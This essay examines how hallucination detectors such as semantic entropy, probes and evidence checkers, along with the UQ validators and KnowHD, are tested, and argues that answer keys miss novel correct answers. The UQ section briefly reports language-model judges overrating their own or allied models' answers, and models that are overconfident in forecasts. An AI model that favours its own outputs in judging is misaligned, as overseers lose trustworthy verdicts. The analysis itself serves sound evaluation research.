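# How to test hallucination detectors on correct answers nobody yet knows

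## What hallucination detectors measure, and what their test scores leave out

A large language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. Researchers usually call the false statement a hallucination, though they disagree about the word's exact meaning. A hallucination detector is any procedure that scores a model's answer for the risk that it is false and flags the answer when the score passes a threshold. People want detectors when nobody has time to check every answer by hand. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) lists invented legal precedents, untrue facts in news articles and errors in radiology as examples of the harm hallucinations can do.

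Developers test a detector on questions that already have answers. They let a model respond, label each response true or false by comparing it with a reference answer, and measure how well the detector's flags agree with the labels. The set of labels is the answer key. This works fairly well for trivia. But an answer key can contain only what someone already knows, so it never includes novel correct answers, which are true answers that no person knew to be true when the model gave them. A detector could pass or reject nearly all of these without changing its test score. The difference would presumably matter to a chemist who uses a detector to sort a model's proposals.

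### Three families of detector

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) describe the common form of a hallucination detector in *Verify when Uncertain*. After the model answers a question, the detector computes a number that should be higher for hallucinations, and flags the answer if the number is above a threshold. Families of detectors differ in where this number comes from.

**Uncertainty detectors** estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, so the simplest detector averages these probabilities over the answer and flags a low average. But a model that is certain about the capital of France still spreads its probability over many phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a low average can reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact.

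Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, measures the spread over meanings instead. It has three steps.

1. Put the same question to the model several times with the randomness of its output switched on. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether answer A implies answer B and whether B implies A, given the question. If both hold, the two answers go into one group.
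3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy of the result.

In symbols, for a question $x$ and groups of meaning $c$:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

When a company hides its model's token probabilities, a detector can estimate each meaning's probability by counting answers. If five of the ten answers share a meaning, that meaning gets a probability of 0.5. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, call this the histogram version. Ten answers with a single meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of five, three and two gives 1.03 (with natural logarithms), and ten different meanings give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. This takes considerable computation, since every question needs ten answers and the number of comparisons grows with the square of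 the number of answers. Ciosek and colleagues matched the original detection quality with 59% of the samples.

In one example, Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked a LLaMA 2 model what the protein STARD10 does. The model gave a different mechanism in each sample: it said the protein regulates a signalling pathway, then the cell's skeleton, then genetic recombination. The entropy was high, and the answers were correctly flagged, because the protein transports lipids. When asked which European country has fado as its national music, the model wrote "Portugal" every time.

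What the formula measures, then, is disagreement. If a model repeats the same falsehood ten times the entropy is zero and the detector lets it pass, a limit that Farquhar and colleagues state openly. They aim only at errors that are arbitrary, in the sense that another random seed would have produced another answer, and they call these confabulations. (Readers of the literature should beware of this word. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use it for nearly the opposite, an error that persists however one rephrases the question.)

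Better formulas for scoring the same sampled answers will probably not help much. Xue and colleagues estimated the best score that any method could reach using only the agreements between a model's sampled answers. They did this by training a neural network on the full table of agreements, with the correct labels supplied. The best existing methods already scored close to that estimate. Comparing the answers with those of a second model raised the estimate, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

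**Probes** use the model's internal activations and ignore the wording of the answer. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a sentence. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a probe called SAPLMA. Its developers collected true and false sentences on several topics, ran them through a language model, and recorded the activations of one layer. They then trained a small classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Given a new sentence, the classifier returns a number between 0 and 1. A probe needs only one pass through the model, so it takes much less computation than semantic entropy. However, it requires access to the model's internals and many training sentences that someone already knew to be true or false.

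**Evidence checkers** look for support outside the model, in documents or a database. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) checks scientific citations against Semantic Scholar, an index of papers. Of 100 citations known to be fabricated, it rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as genuine. An evidence checker's score measures agreement with a collection of texts, which is a decent substitute for truth when the collection covers the subject.

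### AUROC, false flags and misses

A detector can flag a correct answer, which is a false flag, or let a false answer pass, which is a miss. The false-flag rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of false answers that it lets pass. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces misses but adds false flags. For example, the citation tool's miss rate is 6% if a partial match counts as a flag, and 34% if only "likely hallucinated" counts.

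Most papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every false answer ranks above every correct one.

In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, averaged over 30 combinations of task and model. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, and a simple probe reached 0.687. Kang and colleagues tested detectors from all three families on LLaMA-3 8B's answers to 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. SAPLMA, a probe, scored 0.850, semantic entropy 0.799, and a checker that uses Google searches 0.672. The probe's lead over semantic entropy grew on school mathematics problems (0.815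 against 0.699), but semantic entropy scored higher on long biographies (0.682 against 0.651).

I would not read those figures as a ranking for unfamiliar territory.

The probe led on short questions, which Kang and colleagues expected because it had learned from labelled data. When Farquhar and colleagues trained their own probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it performed worse, and questions in a subject where nobody has the answers yet are about as far from the training data as possible.

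Known-answer tests reveal a lot about how often detectors miss false answers. Kim and colleagues ran seven detectors that estimate uncertainty, some of them from internal activations, on the false answers of two mid-sized models. Even when the prompt invited the models to admit ignorance, they still asserted some errors under every rephrasing. The detectors missed half of these errors on average (50.4%), though their miss rates varied widely. These results cover only false answers, so they don't show how the same detectors treat correct ones.

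Audits of flagged output come closer to measuring false flags. They show why some flags are wrong, but they don't give a false-flag rate, because that also requires counting the correct claims that the detector left alone. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four versions of an evidence checker that compared medical claims with cardiology guidelines. Each version flagged between 141 and 157 claims, of which 44.7% to 50.6% were true hallucinations. The other flags came from mistakes by the checker, deviations between sources, or mismatches between versions. *HalluPeer* (2026) manually inspected 200 flagged passages from human-written peer reviews and found that some false flags occurred because the reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

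### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct and already known, 380 are false, and 20 are correct and new. The numbers and the detector's behaviour are invented.

| Kind of answer | Number | Share flagged | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and known | 600 | 5% | 30 | 570 |
| False | 380 | 85% | 323 | 57 |
| Correct and new | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |

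The detector flags 30 + 16 = 46 of the 620 correct answers, a false-flag rate of 7.4%. That rate looks respectable, even though the 16 are four in five of the new truths. Recovering them would require searching all 369 flagged answers.

No standard test would produce even the 7.4% figure, because the 20 new answers would be absent from the test. The false-flag rate would be 30/600, or 5%. A careless answer key could make things worse by marking as false every answer it did not contain. The test would then count 400 false answers and credit the detector with catching 339 of them, so the detector's 16 most serious mistakes would be counted as successes. The miss rate would be 15.3% instead of the true 15.0%, a difference nobody would notice.

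AUROC is no more sensitive to the new answers. It averages over pairs of one correct and one false answer, and the new answers appear in only 20/620, or 3.2%, of the pairs. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the known answers but does as badly as possible on the new ones, ranking them all as riskier than every false answer. Its overall AUROC falls only to 0.95 × 600/620, or 0.92, which would still be a good score in many papers.

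The flag rate on new correct answers should therefore be reported separately and based on enough cases to estimate it well. If a detector flags 16 of 20 such answers, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 58% to 92%. Twenty cases would be enough to show that the detector has a problem, but too few to measure its size precisely.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

The example counts those 16 flags as errors, but not everyone would. Some people define a hallucination as a false output, others as an output unsupported by any source or by anything in the training data. A novel correct answer is not a hallucination under the first definition, but it is under the second, at least until someone checks it and publishes the result.

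The second meaning is the older one. Kim and colleagues trace the early use of the term to systems that summarised or translated a given text, where a hallucination was content unfaithful to that text. When language models began to answer questions without a source, some authors redefined hallucination as false claims about the world, while others kept defining it as unsupported claims. Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error, the definition Kim and colleagues prefer.

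Many definitions mix the two ideas. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination broadly as fluent output that is incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to its context. Kang and colleagues describe one class of hallucination as invented information that does not exist in reality, but also include claims that no available source can verify. A new and true claim about a protein could easily fit the second part of that description but not the first.

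The instructions for labelling have the same ambiguity. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detection, annotators counted an unsupported or fabricated claim presented as fact as a hallucination, and judged the answers against verified answers and evidence. Their agreement was close to perfect, with Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is complete) at 0.94 or above for all 17 models. This shows that they applied the rule consistently, but the rule could still mislabel a discovery. The labelling prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) is more careful, because under it correct details missing from the reference answer are not hallucinations. However, anything the reference explicitly contradicts still counts as one, so if a model corrected an error in the reference, the correction would be labelled a hallucination.

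Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, examines the consequences of the support-based definition for scientific models that generate molecular structures or weather forecasts, not for language models. He discusses a proposal to call an output $x$ a hallucination, and discard it, when its estimated probability density $q(x)$ is at or below a small threshold $\epsilon$. On artificial data, this filter removed 95% of the bad samples and kept most of the good ones. Rathkopf accepts that result because the researchers had built the data and knew what belonged in it. In real research, an output that falls between familiar patterns may be an error or a discovery. He argues that if hallucination were only deviation from the training data, every genuine discovery would count as a hallucination and the filter would remove nearly all of them. He proposes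 asking instead whether the output misrepresents the thing under study.

The argument also applies to how hallucination is defined for language models, though it doesn't provide an error rate for any detector. Under the support-based definition, the 16 flags in the worked example count as correct detections, and the four new truths that passed count as misses. The careless answer key gave the same result, but here it follows from a principle. A warning that no source supports a claim can be accurate and useful to a researcher, but it doesn't mean the claim is false. Asking how often detectors reject new truths only makes sense if hallucination means falsehood, so the term has that meaning from here on.

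### What could replace the missing answer key

Two searches of arXiv, the preprint server, found no study that directly measured how often detectors wrongly flag novel correct answers. The searches did not cover the wider web, news or the medical database PubMed, so such a study may exist elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues want a method that works on questions "to which humans might not know the answer", but they score it against the reference answers of existing datasets.

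Researchers have proposed or built five kinds of substitute, mostly to score the models that answer and not the detectors.

- Hard questions with known answers replace the unsolved questions with solved ones of similar difficulty.
- Questions about facts that postdate training use answers that people now know but that were not available when the model learned.
- Unpublished results held back by their authors provide answers that a few people know and that no public text contains.
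- Conjectures that a computer can check let a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, supply the label after the model has answered.
- Claims scored after they have been checked wait for an experiment or an expert to settle what the model said, and only then compare the verdict with the detector's flag.

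## The case for testing on hard questions with known answers

Unsolved problems have no answer key, so the easiest way to estimate how a detector treats answers to them is to test it on very hard problems that somebody has already solved. These solved problems are a surrogate dataset, and the researcher assumes that the results carry over to unsolved ones.

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and built detectors to screen models' answers to them. They call these detectors validators. Each is a set of prompts asking a language model to judge an answer without an answer key. Because the unsolved questions had no known answers to score the validators against, Nie and colleagues scored them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions written by experts in many fields, who also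 supplied the answers.

### Why known questions are attractive

The obvious reason to test on questions with known answers is cost. Nie and colleagues judged that having experts assess every verdict might be too expensive at scale. A detector's false-flag rate is measured only on correct answers, and models give few of those to hard questions. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way can take 96 correct answers, which means collecting about 740 answers if models get 13% of the questions right and 9,600 if they get 1% right. On unsolved questions, an expert would have to read each one.

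The labels are also fixed in advance, so a detector's output can't influence which answers people check, and two groups can test different detectors a year apart against the same answer key.

Trivia mostly falls within a model's knowledge, whereas the models of mid-2025 failed most of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, as they do on unsolved questions. A validator is not given the answer key, so whether one exists may make little difference to how it performs. Even if good results on the exam didn't carry over to unsolved questions, bad ones probably would. If a detector rejects most correct answers to hard exam questions, there is little reason to expect it to do better on correct answers that nobody has seen before.

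Nie and colleagues also argue that if checking an answer is easier than solving the problem, a validator could be useful on problems it can't solve itself. They sampled 500 of the exam's questions that weren't multiple-choice and had models of increasing ability answer them and judge one another's answers. The models' accuracy as judges rose faster than their accuracy as answerers. OpenAI's o3 answered only 20% of the questions correctly but judged 65% of other models' answers correctly.

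The 65% is less impressive than it sounds, though, because a judge that rejected every answer would score higher whenever fewer than 35% of the answers were correct.

### How benchmarks assign labels

A label in a known-answer test is only as good as the comparison with the reference answer. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 31 measures of a model's uncertainty, using questions from seven datasets. They labeled the training and test answers by converting each answer and reference into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and computing the cosine similarity between the two. An answer counted as correct if its similarity to any reference was above 0.85, and as a hallucination otherwise. They excluded cases where no meaningful comparison was possible.

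This rule measures resemblance, so a correct answer that gives a different but equally valid example may score below 0.85, and a false answer with one wrong digit may score above it. Bera and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is an imperfect measure of correctness, particularly when a question has several answers or the error is subtle. Under their rule, 81% of the model's answers to Natural Questions (real Google queries) and 85% of its answers to MuSiQue (questions that need several steps of reasoning) counted as hallucinations. Some of those answers were presumably true but worded differently, and the labels don't show how many.

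A language model can make the comparison more intelligently. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using GPT-4o-mini as the labeller. The labeller receives the question, any accompanying context, a list of "Acceptable Truths" and sometimes a list of known wrong answers, then labels the response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. It can recognise that "It was written by Shakespeare" matches "William Shakespeare".

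The labeller has no label for an answer that is true but missing from the reference answers. One example in its prompt is a question about the core temperature of Kepler-186f, a planet orbiting another star, for which the only acceptable truth is "Unknown". The model responds that it lacks the data, and the labeller records an abstention, which Li and colleagues leave out of the detectors' scores. If the model had stated a temperature, the labeller would presumably have marked it a "hallucination", even if the temperature were right. Li and colleagues concede that correct responses absent from the references "may be difficult to label automatically", and they describe their labels as grounded in references, not as certified by people.

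When a label is wrong in this way, a detector gets credit for flagging a true answer, as it did under the careless answer key in the worked example. In a test on known questions, this is noise that a careful labeller can reduce. But adding unsolved questions to such a benchmark would not make it a test of novel correct answers, because every correct answer to those questions would be missing from the references.

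### Benchmarks of "unanswerable" questions

Some benchmarks contain questions that nobody can answer yet, but they count abstaining as the right response. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 language models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Its main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains, so it evaluates the models rather than hallucination detectors.

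Many of the questions have no right answer. For example, one is about how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't given, and no amount of insight could determine the dose. But two of the six categories are different.

- "Answer Unknown" covers questions without a documented, commonly agreed answer. A model could in principle find the true answer to some of these.
- "Stale" covers events after a model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues treat a question from the FreshQA dataset as unanswerable if its correct answer has changed since the latest training cutoff among the models. The true answer exists, and people know it.

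In both categories, a model that gives a definite answer is scored as failing to abstain, even if the answer is true. However, Kirichenko and colleagues count answers with caveats or expressions of uncertainty as abstentions, so a model that offered a correct conjecture and called it a conjecture could pass. A small language model decides whether each response is an abstention, and its labels are imperfect, agreeing with human annotators 88% of the time.

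The models tested in *AbstentionBench* had already learned much of the desired behaviour for unknown answers. Abstention was close to perfect on one set of "known unknowns", but close to zero on a medical dataset with missing information. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. On FreshQA, more accurate models tended to abstain less. *AbstentionBench* treats all these results as a reliability problem, which is fair for most of its questions.

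*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) follows the same convention and cites several earlier studies of abstention on unanswerable questions. It finds that reasoning models often fail to abstain even though their internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, and it proposes a way to make them abstain more often.

A benchmark of this kind can't measure how often a detector wrongly flags new truths, because under its labels an answer to an open question is never the right response. Training on these labels could even make a detector worse, since it could learn to recognise open questions and flag any answer to them.

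### The UQ validators on Humanity's Last Exam

The experiment in *UQ* comes closer to what is needed, since it scores detectors and counts the correct answers they reject. Nie and colleagues took 500 questions from the exam and had five models answer 100 each: o3, o4-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then compared many validators on the 500 answers, ranging from a plain prompt asking whether the answer was correct to pipelines of three checks.

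1. **Cycle consistency.** A model guesses the question from the answer alone. A judge compares the guess with the original question and decides whether the answer addresses it.
2. **Facts and logic.** The judge looks for false claims, miscalculations and faulty reasoning.
3. **Correctness.** The judge works out its own full or partial solution, compares the answer with it, and rejects anything wrong or incomplete.

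The judge performs each check three times, and an answer moves on only if all three verdicts are favourable. In the strictest version, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each run the whole pipeline and both must approve, so an answer needs 18 favourable verdicts. Unanimity on this scale is demanding. If the verdicts were independent and each had a 92.5% chance of approving a correct answer, only about a quarter of correct answers would get through. (Verdicts from the same model are surely not independent, so this only illustrates how small chances of rejection add up.)

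Nie and colleagues report recall, the share of correct answers that pass, and precision, the share of passed answers that are correct. The false-flag rate is 100% minus recall. Recall was 78.46% for o3 with the plain prompt and 24.62% for the strictest pipeline, so the strictest pipeline flagged about three quarters of the correct answers. Its precision was 40% and its accuracy was 85.4%.

The percentages are enough to recover the counts, and they fit 65 correct answers and 435 false ones. A recall of 24.62% means that 16 of the 65 correct answers passed. A precision of 40% means that those 16 were among 40 answers that passed, so 24 false answers also passed. The pipeline therefore gave the right verdict on 16 correct answers and 411 false ones, or 427 of 500, which is exactly 85.4%.

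The table gives the same reconstruction for several validators. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers passed and the share of false answers flagged. Two of the runs seem to be missing a few answers. The plain prompt's figures fit 499 answers, and the o3 pipeline's figures fit 496, of which 64 were correct.

| Validator | Correct answers passed | False answers passed | False-flag rate | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
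|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 51 | 195 | 21.5% | 20.7% | 58.1% | 66.8% |
| o3, correctness check, majority of three | 42 | 114 | 35.4% | 26.9% | 72.6% | 69.2% |
| o3, three-check pipeline | 22 | 49 | 65.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 61.5% |
| o3 and Gemini pipelines, both must approve | 16 | 24 | 75.4% | 40.0% | 85.4% | 59.5% |
| Flag everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 87.0% | 50.0% |

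The last row shows an imaginary detector that flags every answer as false. It correctly flags all 435 false answers and wrongly flags all 65 correct ones, so its accuracy is 435/500, or 87%. None of the validators that Nie and colleagues tested reached that figure.

The validators are still useful. The strictest pipeline passed 24.6% of correct answers and 5.5% of false ones, so an answer that passed was three times as likely to be correct as one drawn at random. Flagging everything gives no such information. But the comparison shows that higher accuracy on a set like this isn't evidence of progress. When 87% of answers are false, a validator can gain accuracy simply by rejecting more, which explains much of the rise from 58.1% to 85.4%. On balanced accuracy, which gives correct and false answers equal weight, the strictest pipeline does worse than the plain prompt, and a majority vote over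 three runs of a single check has the best result in the table.

The false-flag rate of the strictest pipeline is also uncertain, because it is based on only 65 answers. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, as before) runs from 64% to 84%, so even at the low end the pipeline would flag most correct answers.

### Was strictness the right choice?

Nie and colleagues deliberately made their validators strict. They say a validator's main purpose is to rule out false answers, not to prove an answer correct, and they give two reasons for accepting low recall. First, unsolved questions can look easier than they are, so models may produce and approve answers that are promising but wrong. Second, a human expert must check every answer that passes, and experts' time is expensive.

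Their results support the worry about promising but wrong answers. With the plain prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 386 of the 435 false answers. Among the simple validators, Gemini also overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's. The o3 pipeline removed most of this bias.

The argument from experts' time depends on how much a correct answer is worth. With no validator, an expert would read 7.7 answers for every correct one found. The plain prompt reduces this to 4.8 and the strictest pipeline to 2.5, but the strictest pipeline leaves the expert with only 16 correct answers, compared with 51 for the plain prompt. To recover the other 35, the expert would have to read 206 more answers, about six for each. For a question that has gone unanswered for years, six readings seem a modest effort, unless each takes an expert several days.

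A strict validator makes much more sense when correct answers are rarer, at least for a team with few experts. Correct answers probably are rarer on unsolved questions. When people later checked answers that had passed on 91 of the unsolved questions, they accepted only 10. Suppose that 1% of answers are correct and that the validators' error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 answers, the plain prompt would pass 78 correct and about 4,450 false ones, while the strictest pipeline would pass 25 correct and about 550 false ones. Experts using the plain prompt would have to read more than 70 extra answers for each additional correct one.

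So the reason holds up for screening, but it assumes that making a validator stricter raises its precision, which isn't always true. When Nie and colleagues extended the o3 pipeline from three iterations to five, recall fell from 34.4% to 25.4%, and precision also fell, from 31.0% to 26.2%. They point out that a validator has no smoothly adjustable threshold. Even the two-model pipeline's 40% precision comes from only 40 passed answers, and its confidence interval of 26% to 55% includes the single-model pipeline's 31%.

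A strict pipeline also flags correct answers, and this can be measured only on questions with known answers. On unsolved questions, experts can read the answers that pass and learn the precision, but nobody reads the flagged ones, so any correct answers among them go unnoticed. We know that the pipeline flags about three quarters of correct answers only because it was tested on the exam, which is perhaps the best argument for surrogate datasets.

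It is harder to say whether the rate would be similar for novel correct answers. In the fact check, the judge is instructed to consider whether claims "align with established knowledge in the relevant domain". A correct answer to an exam question usually does, while a new result may go beyond established knowledge or contradict it. The judge is also instructed to lean towards accepting a statement when unsure, which should make it more likely to accept a new claim that nothing contradicts. In the correctness check, the judge compares the answer with its own attempt at a solution, and o3 solved only a fifth of the exam questions. Its attempts at unsolved questions would presumably be worse. However, this check also rejects answers that are right but incomplete, so some of the false flags on the exam may be due to missing detail rather than doubt about the conclusion.

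### The check on 30 answered questions

Nie and colleagues tested whether their results carry over to another dataset. They set aside 30 questions that met the same criteria as the 500 unsolved ones but had known answers, for example because the asker had accepted a reply on Stack Exchange, and applied the same validators without further tuning. They report that the pattern of accuracy closely matched that on the exam, including the gap between answering and checking, and take this as evidence that validators transfer.

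Thirty questions are enough to detect a collapse in a validator's accuracy, but not much else. If a validator gave the right verdict on 24 of 30 answers, its accuracy would be 80%, with a confidence interval from 63% to 90%. The false-flag rate would be far less certain, because at the exam's rate of 13%, a model would answer only about four of the 30 questions correctly. If the validator flagged three of those four, the interval would run from 30% to 95%. Having several models answer each question would produce more answers, but still to only 30 questions. Matching accuracy on both sets is also weak evidence when most answers are false, since a validator that rejects nearly everything will score well on both.

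Nie and colleagues also used the 30 questions to inform the design of the validators, so the questions weren't fully independent of the validators either. They came from the same source as the unsolved questions and passed through the same filters, so they test whether a validator can handle questions people ask out of real need, not only exam questions. But people had already answered all 30, and the accepted answers were public on Stack Exchange, so they could have been in a model's training data.

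## The case for questions about facts that postdate training

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had published when its developers collected the training data. So a researcher can take facts established after the model's training cutoff (the date its training data end), hide all later sources from the detector, and score the detector's flags against what people know now. Suppose a model's training data end in December 2023, and in 2024 several laboratories report that a certain drug suppresses a certain gene. By 2026 a researcher can look up the result in a database and label the model's answer with very little work, even though the result wasn't in the training data.

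The answer has to be missing from everything the detector draws on, which varies by detector. An uncertainty detector or a probe reads the model being tested, so it is enough that the fact postdates that model's training cutoff. An evidence checker also needs a document library that ends at the same date. Many detectors use another language model, for example to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and if that model is newer, its training data may include the right answer.

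### Own answers and handed statements

There are two versions of the test, and they measure different things.

In one version of the test, the model answers a question and the detector judges the answer. This gives the false-flag rate on the model's own correct answers, which a scientist sorting a model's proposals would want to know. But correct answers are scarce. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that locates models' cutoffs by asking about dated events, excludes questions that general knowledge could answer. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, one model earned the top score only 20 times, and some of those 20 were probably grading errors. Many models also refuse to answer, which leaves the detector nothing to judge. On questions about events after the date at which a model's knowledge drops off, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5-Flash. A test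 of detectors therefore needs questions about facts that a model could work out without having read them.

In the other version, the researcher gives the detector a true statement, usually along with a false variant. Each new fact then supplies a correct item. But this measures how a detector responds to true statements in general, including ones the model would never have produced. It also doesn't suit some detectors, such as semantic entropy, which scores a model's own sampled answers rather than a statement somebody else wrote. One could check whether the statement agrees with the sampled answers, but that would be a different detector.

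Who wrote an answer may also affect detectors that ask a model how confident it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) shows models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, and asks for their confidence that it is correct. If models are more confident in their own replies, as the title suggests, a correct answer would get a lower confidence score when the user supplies it, and testing with supplied answers would overstate the false-flag rate.

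### TruthHypo, a test built from biomedical relations

The most relevant example of the first version is *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark called TruthHypo to score models and a detector called KnowHD to screen the models' hypotheses. Research on automated discovery has long split the literature by date, but this experiment also includes a detector.

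TruthHypo starts from PubTator 3.0, a database of relations between genes, chemicals and diseases extracted from scientific papers. Xiong and colleagues put relations from papers published before 2023 in a "seen" group and relations from papers published "after 2024" in an "unseen" group. They presumably mean 2024 onward, since they also describe the unseen relations as unavailable before 2024. They removed every unseen relation whose two entities were already linked in the seen group, and kept only relations that several papers had found.

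The result is 2,024 test items: 1,209 pairs of a chemical and a gene, 268 of a disease and a gene, and 547 of two genes. The model receives the two names and must reason to one of three answers, which for a chemical and a gene are a positive correlation, a negative correlation or no relation. In some runs the model worked from memory alone, and in others it also received relations from the seen group, documents from before 2023, or both.

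A test of false flags needs correct answers, and the models mostly did better than guessing. Always choosing the most common label for each type of pair would score 41%. From memory alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.8% and GPT-4o scored 61.8%. With both outside sources, they scored 59.9% and 67.0%. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.2% from memory and fell to 39.6% with both sources.

### How KnowHD can pass a new conclusion

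An evidence checker that searched the old literature for a new relation would find nothing and flag the relation as a hallucination. KnowHD avoids this by checking the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

1. A language model splits the hypothesis and its rationale into separate claims.
2. For each claim, KnowHD retrieves the eight documents from before 2023 that best match the claim's words. It can also look up relations in the seen group between the entities that the claim mentions.
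3. A language model decides whether this material supports the claim, and answers 1 or 0.
4. The hypothesis gets a groundedness score, which is the share of its claims that have support.

In symbols, for a hypothesis $h$ with a set of claims $C(h)$:

$$\text{groundedness}(h) = \frac{1}{|C(h)|}\sum_{p \in C(h)} \mathbb{1}[\text{the old sources support } p]$$

Suppose a model's answer has five premises: drug A blocks enzyme B, B activates protein C, C switches on gene D, D is active in the liver, and A reaches the liver. Its conclusion is that A suppresses D. If the old literature supports the premises but not the conclusion, the answer still scores 5/6, or 83%, because the new conclusion is only one of the six claims.

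The score would still be 83% if the model had wrongly concluded from the same premises that A *increases* D, because KnowHD checks each claim separately and not whether the conclusion follows. A long rationale full of textbook facts also scores better than a short one with the same conclusion. Xiong and colleagues found related errors among highly grounded hypotheses. In some, the model wrongly inferred that there was no relation despite evidence for one, and in others it just paraphrased the documents it had received.

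The score also depends heavily on the library. In chemical-gene rationales that GPT-4o-mini wrote after receiving relations from the database, KnowHD supported 51% of the claims using the literature alone and 73% using the literature and the database together. The rationales were the same, so a threshold set with both sources would flag far more hypotheses if KnowHD had only the literature.

### What KnowHD's results show

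When GPT-4o-mini had both outside sources, 60.96% of all its chemical-gene hypotheses were correct, while 72.77% of those with groundedness above 80% were correct. So groundedness helps predict whether a hypothesis is correct even when the conclusion is newer than every source the detector can consult. This is encouraging for detectors that check claims against evidence, which might be expected to fail on anything new.

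Xiong and colleagues report neither a false-flag rate nor an AUROC for KnowHD. The 72.77% is the precision of the hypotheses that pass, and the false-flag rate can't be calculated from it without knowing how many pass. If a fifth of the hypotheses scored above 80%, the detector would flag 76% of the correct ones. If half did, it would flag 40%, and if four fifths did, under 5%. The published accuracies are consistent with all three rates. The false-flag rate should be easy to compute from the groundedness scores and labels that Xiong and colleagues already had.

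GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidate hypotheses per question, and KnowHD picked the one with the highest groundedness score. With both outside sources, this raised accuracy from 59.93% to 63.44% and beat a majority vote among the candidates. When the model worked from memory, however, groundedness reached 59.83% and the majority vote 61.86%. That gap is about 41 of 2,024 questions, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily. But a majority vote uses agreement among repeated answers, as semantic entropy does, and here it identified new truths slightly better than a search of the old literature. This is modest evidence that uncertainty detectors can be useful on facts a model has never read.

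The human study covers free-form hypotheses instead of pairs of entities. GPT-4o-mini wrote five hypotheses for each background text, and Xiong and colleagues kept 54 pairs in which one hypothesis was much better grounded than the other. Two experts judged which hypothesis in each pair was more likely to be true, and they picked the better-grounded one in 59.26% of their judgments.

This measures perceived truth, since nobody tested the hypotheses, and experts may prefer a well-supported hypothesis for the same reason that KnowHD does. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.027 suggests. That value matches a one-sided test on 64 choices out of 108, which treats the two experts' verdicts on the same pair as independent, even though they agreed 80% of the time. With 54 pairs and the same percentage, the p-value would be about 0.09.

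### Handing models new scientific results

The second version has been used in larger tests, though most of them score language models acting as judges, so they are closest to tests of validators. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They turned each into several questions, including whether a stated result would be achieved by a given date, and altered some of the results to make false variants. Six models answered questions about advances that came after their own training cutoffs.

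On the yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%, accuracy ranged from 45% to 53% in the paper's main table, though the text gives a minimum of 43.5%. The models were also overconfident. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was between 0.16 and 0.31. This comes close to a test of an uncertainty detector on new facts, and it shows that a model's confidence in these verdicts is a poor guide to whether they are right.

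When verdicts are no better than chance, the false-flag rate is roughly the share of all claims the model rejects. That share varied because GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaned towards yes, most others leaned towards no, and only DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced. So models with almost the same accuracy could have very different false-flag rates.

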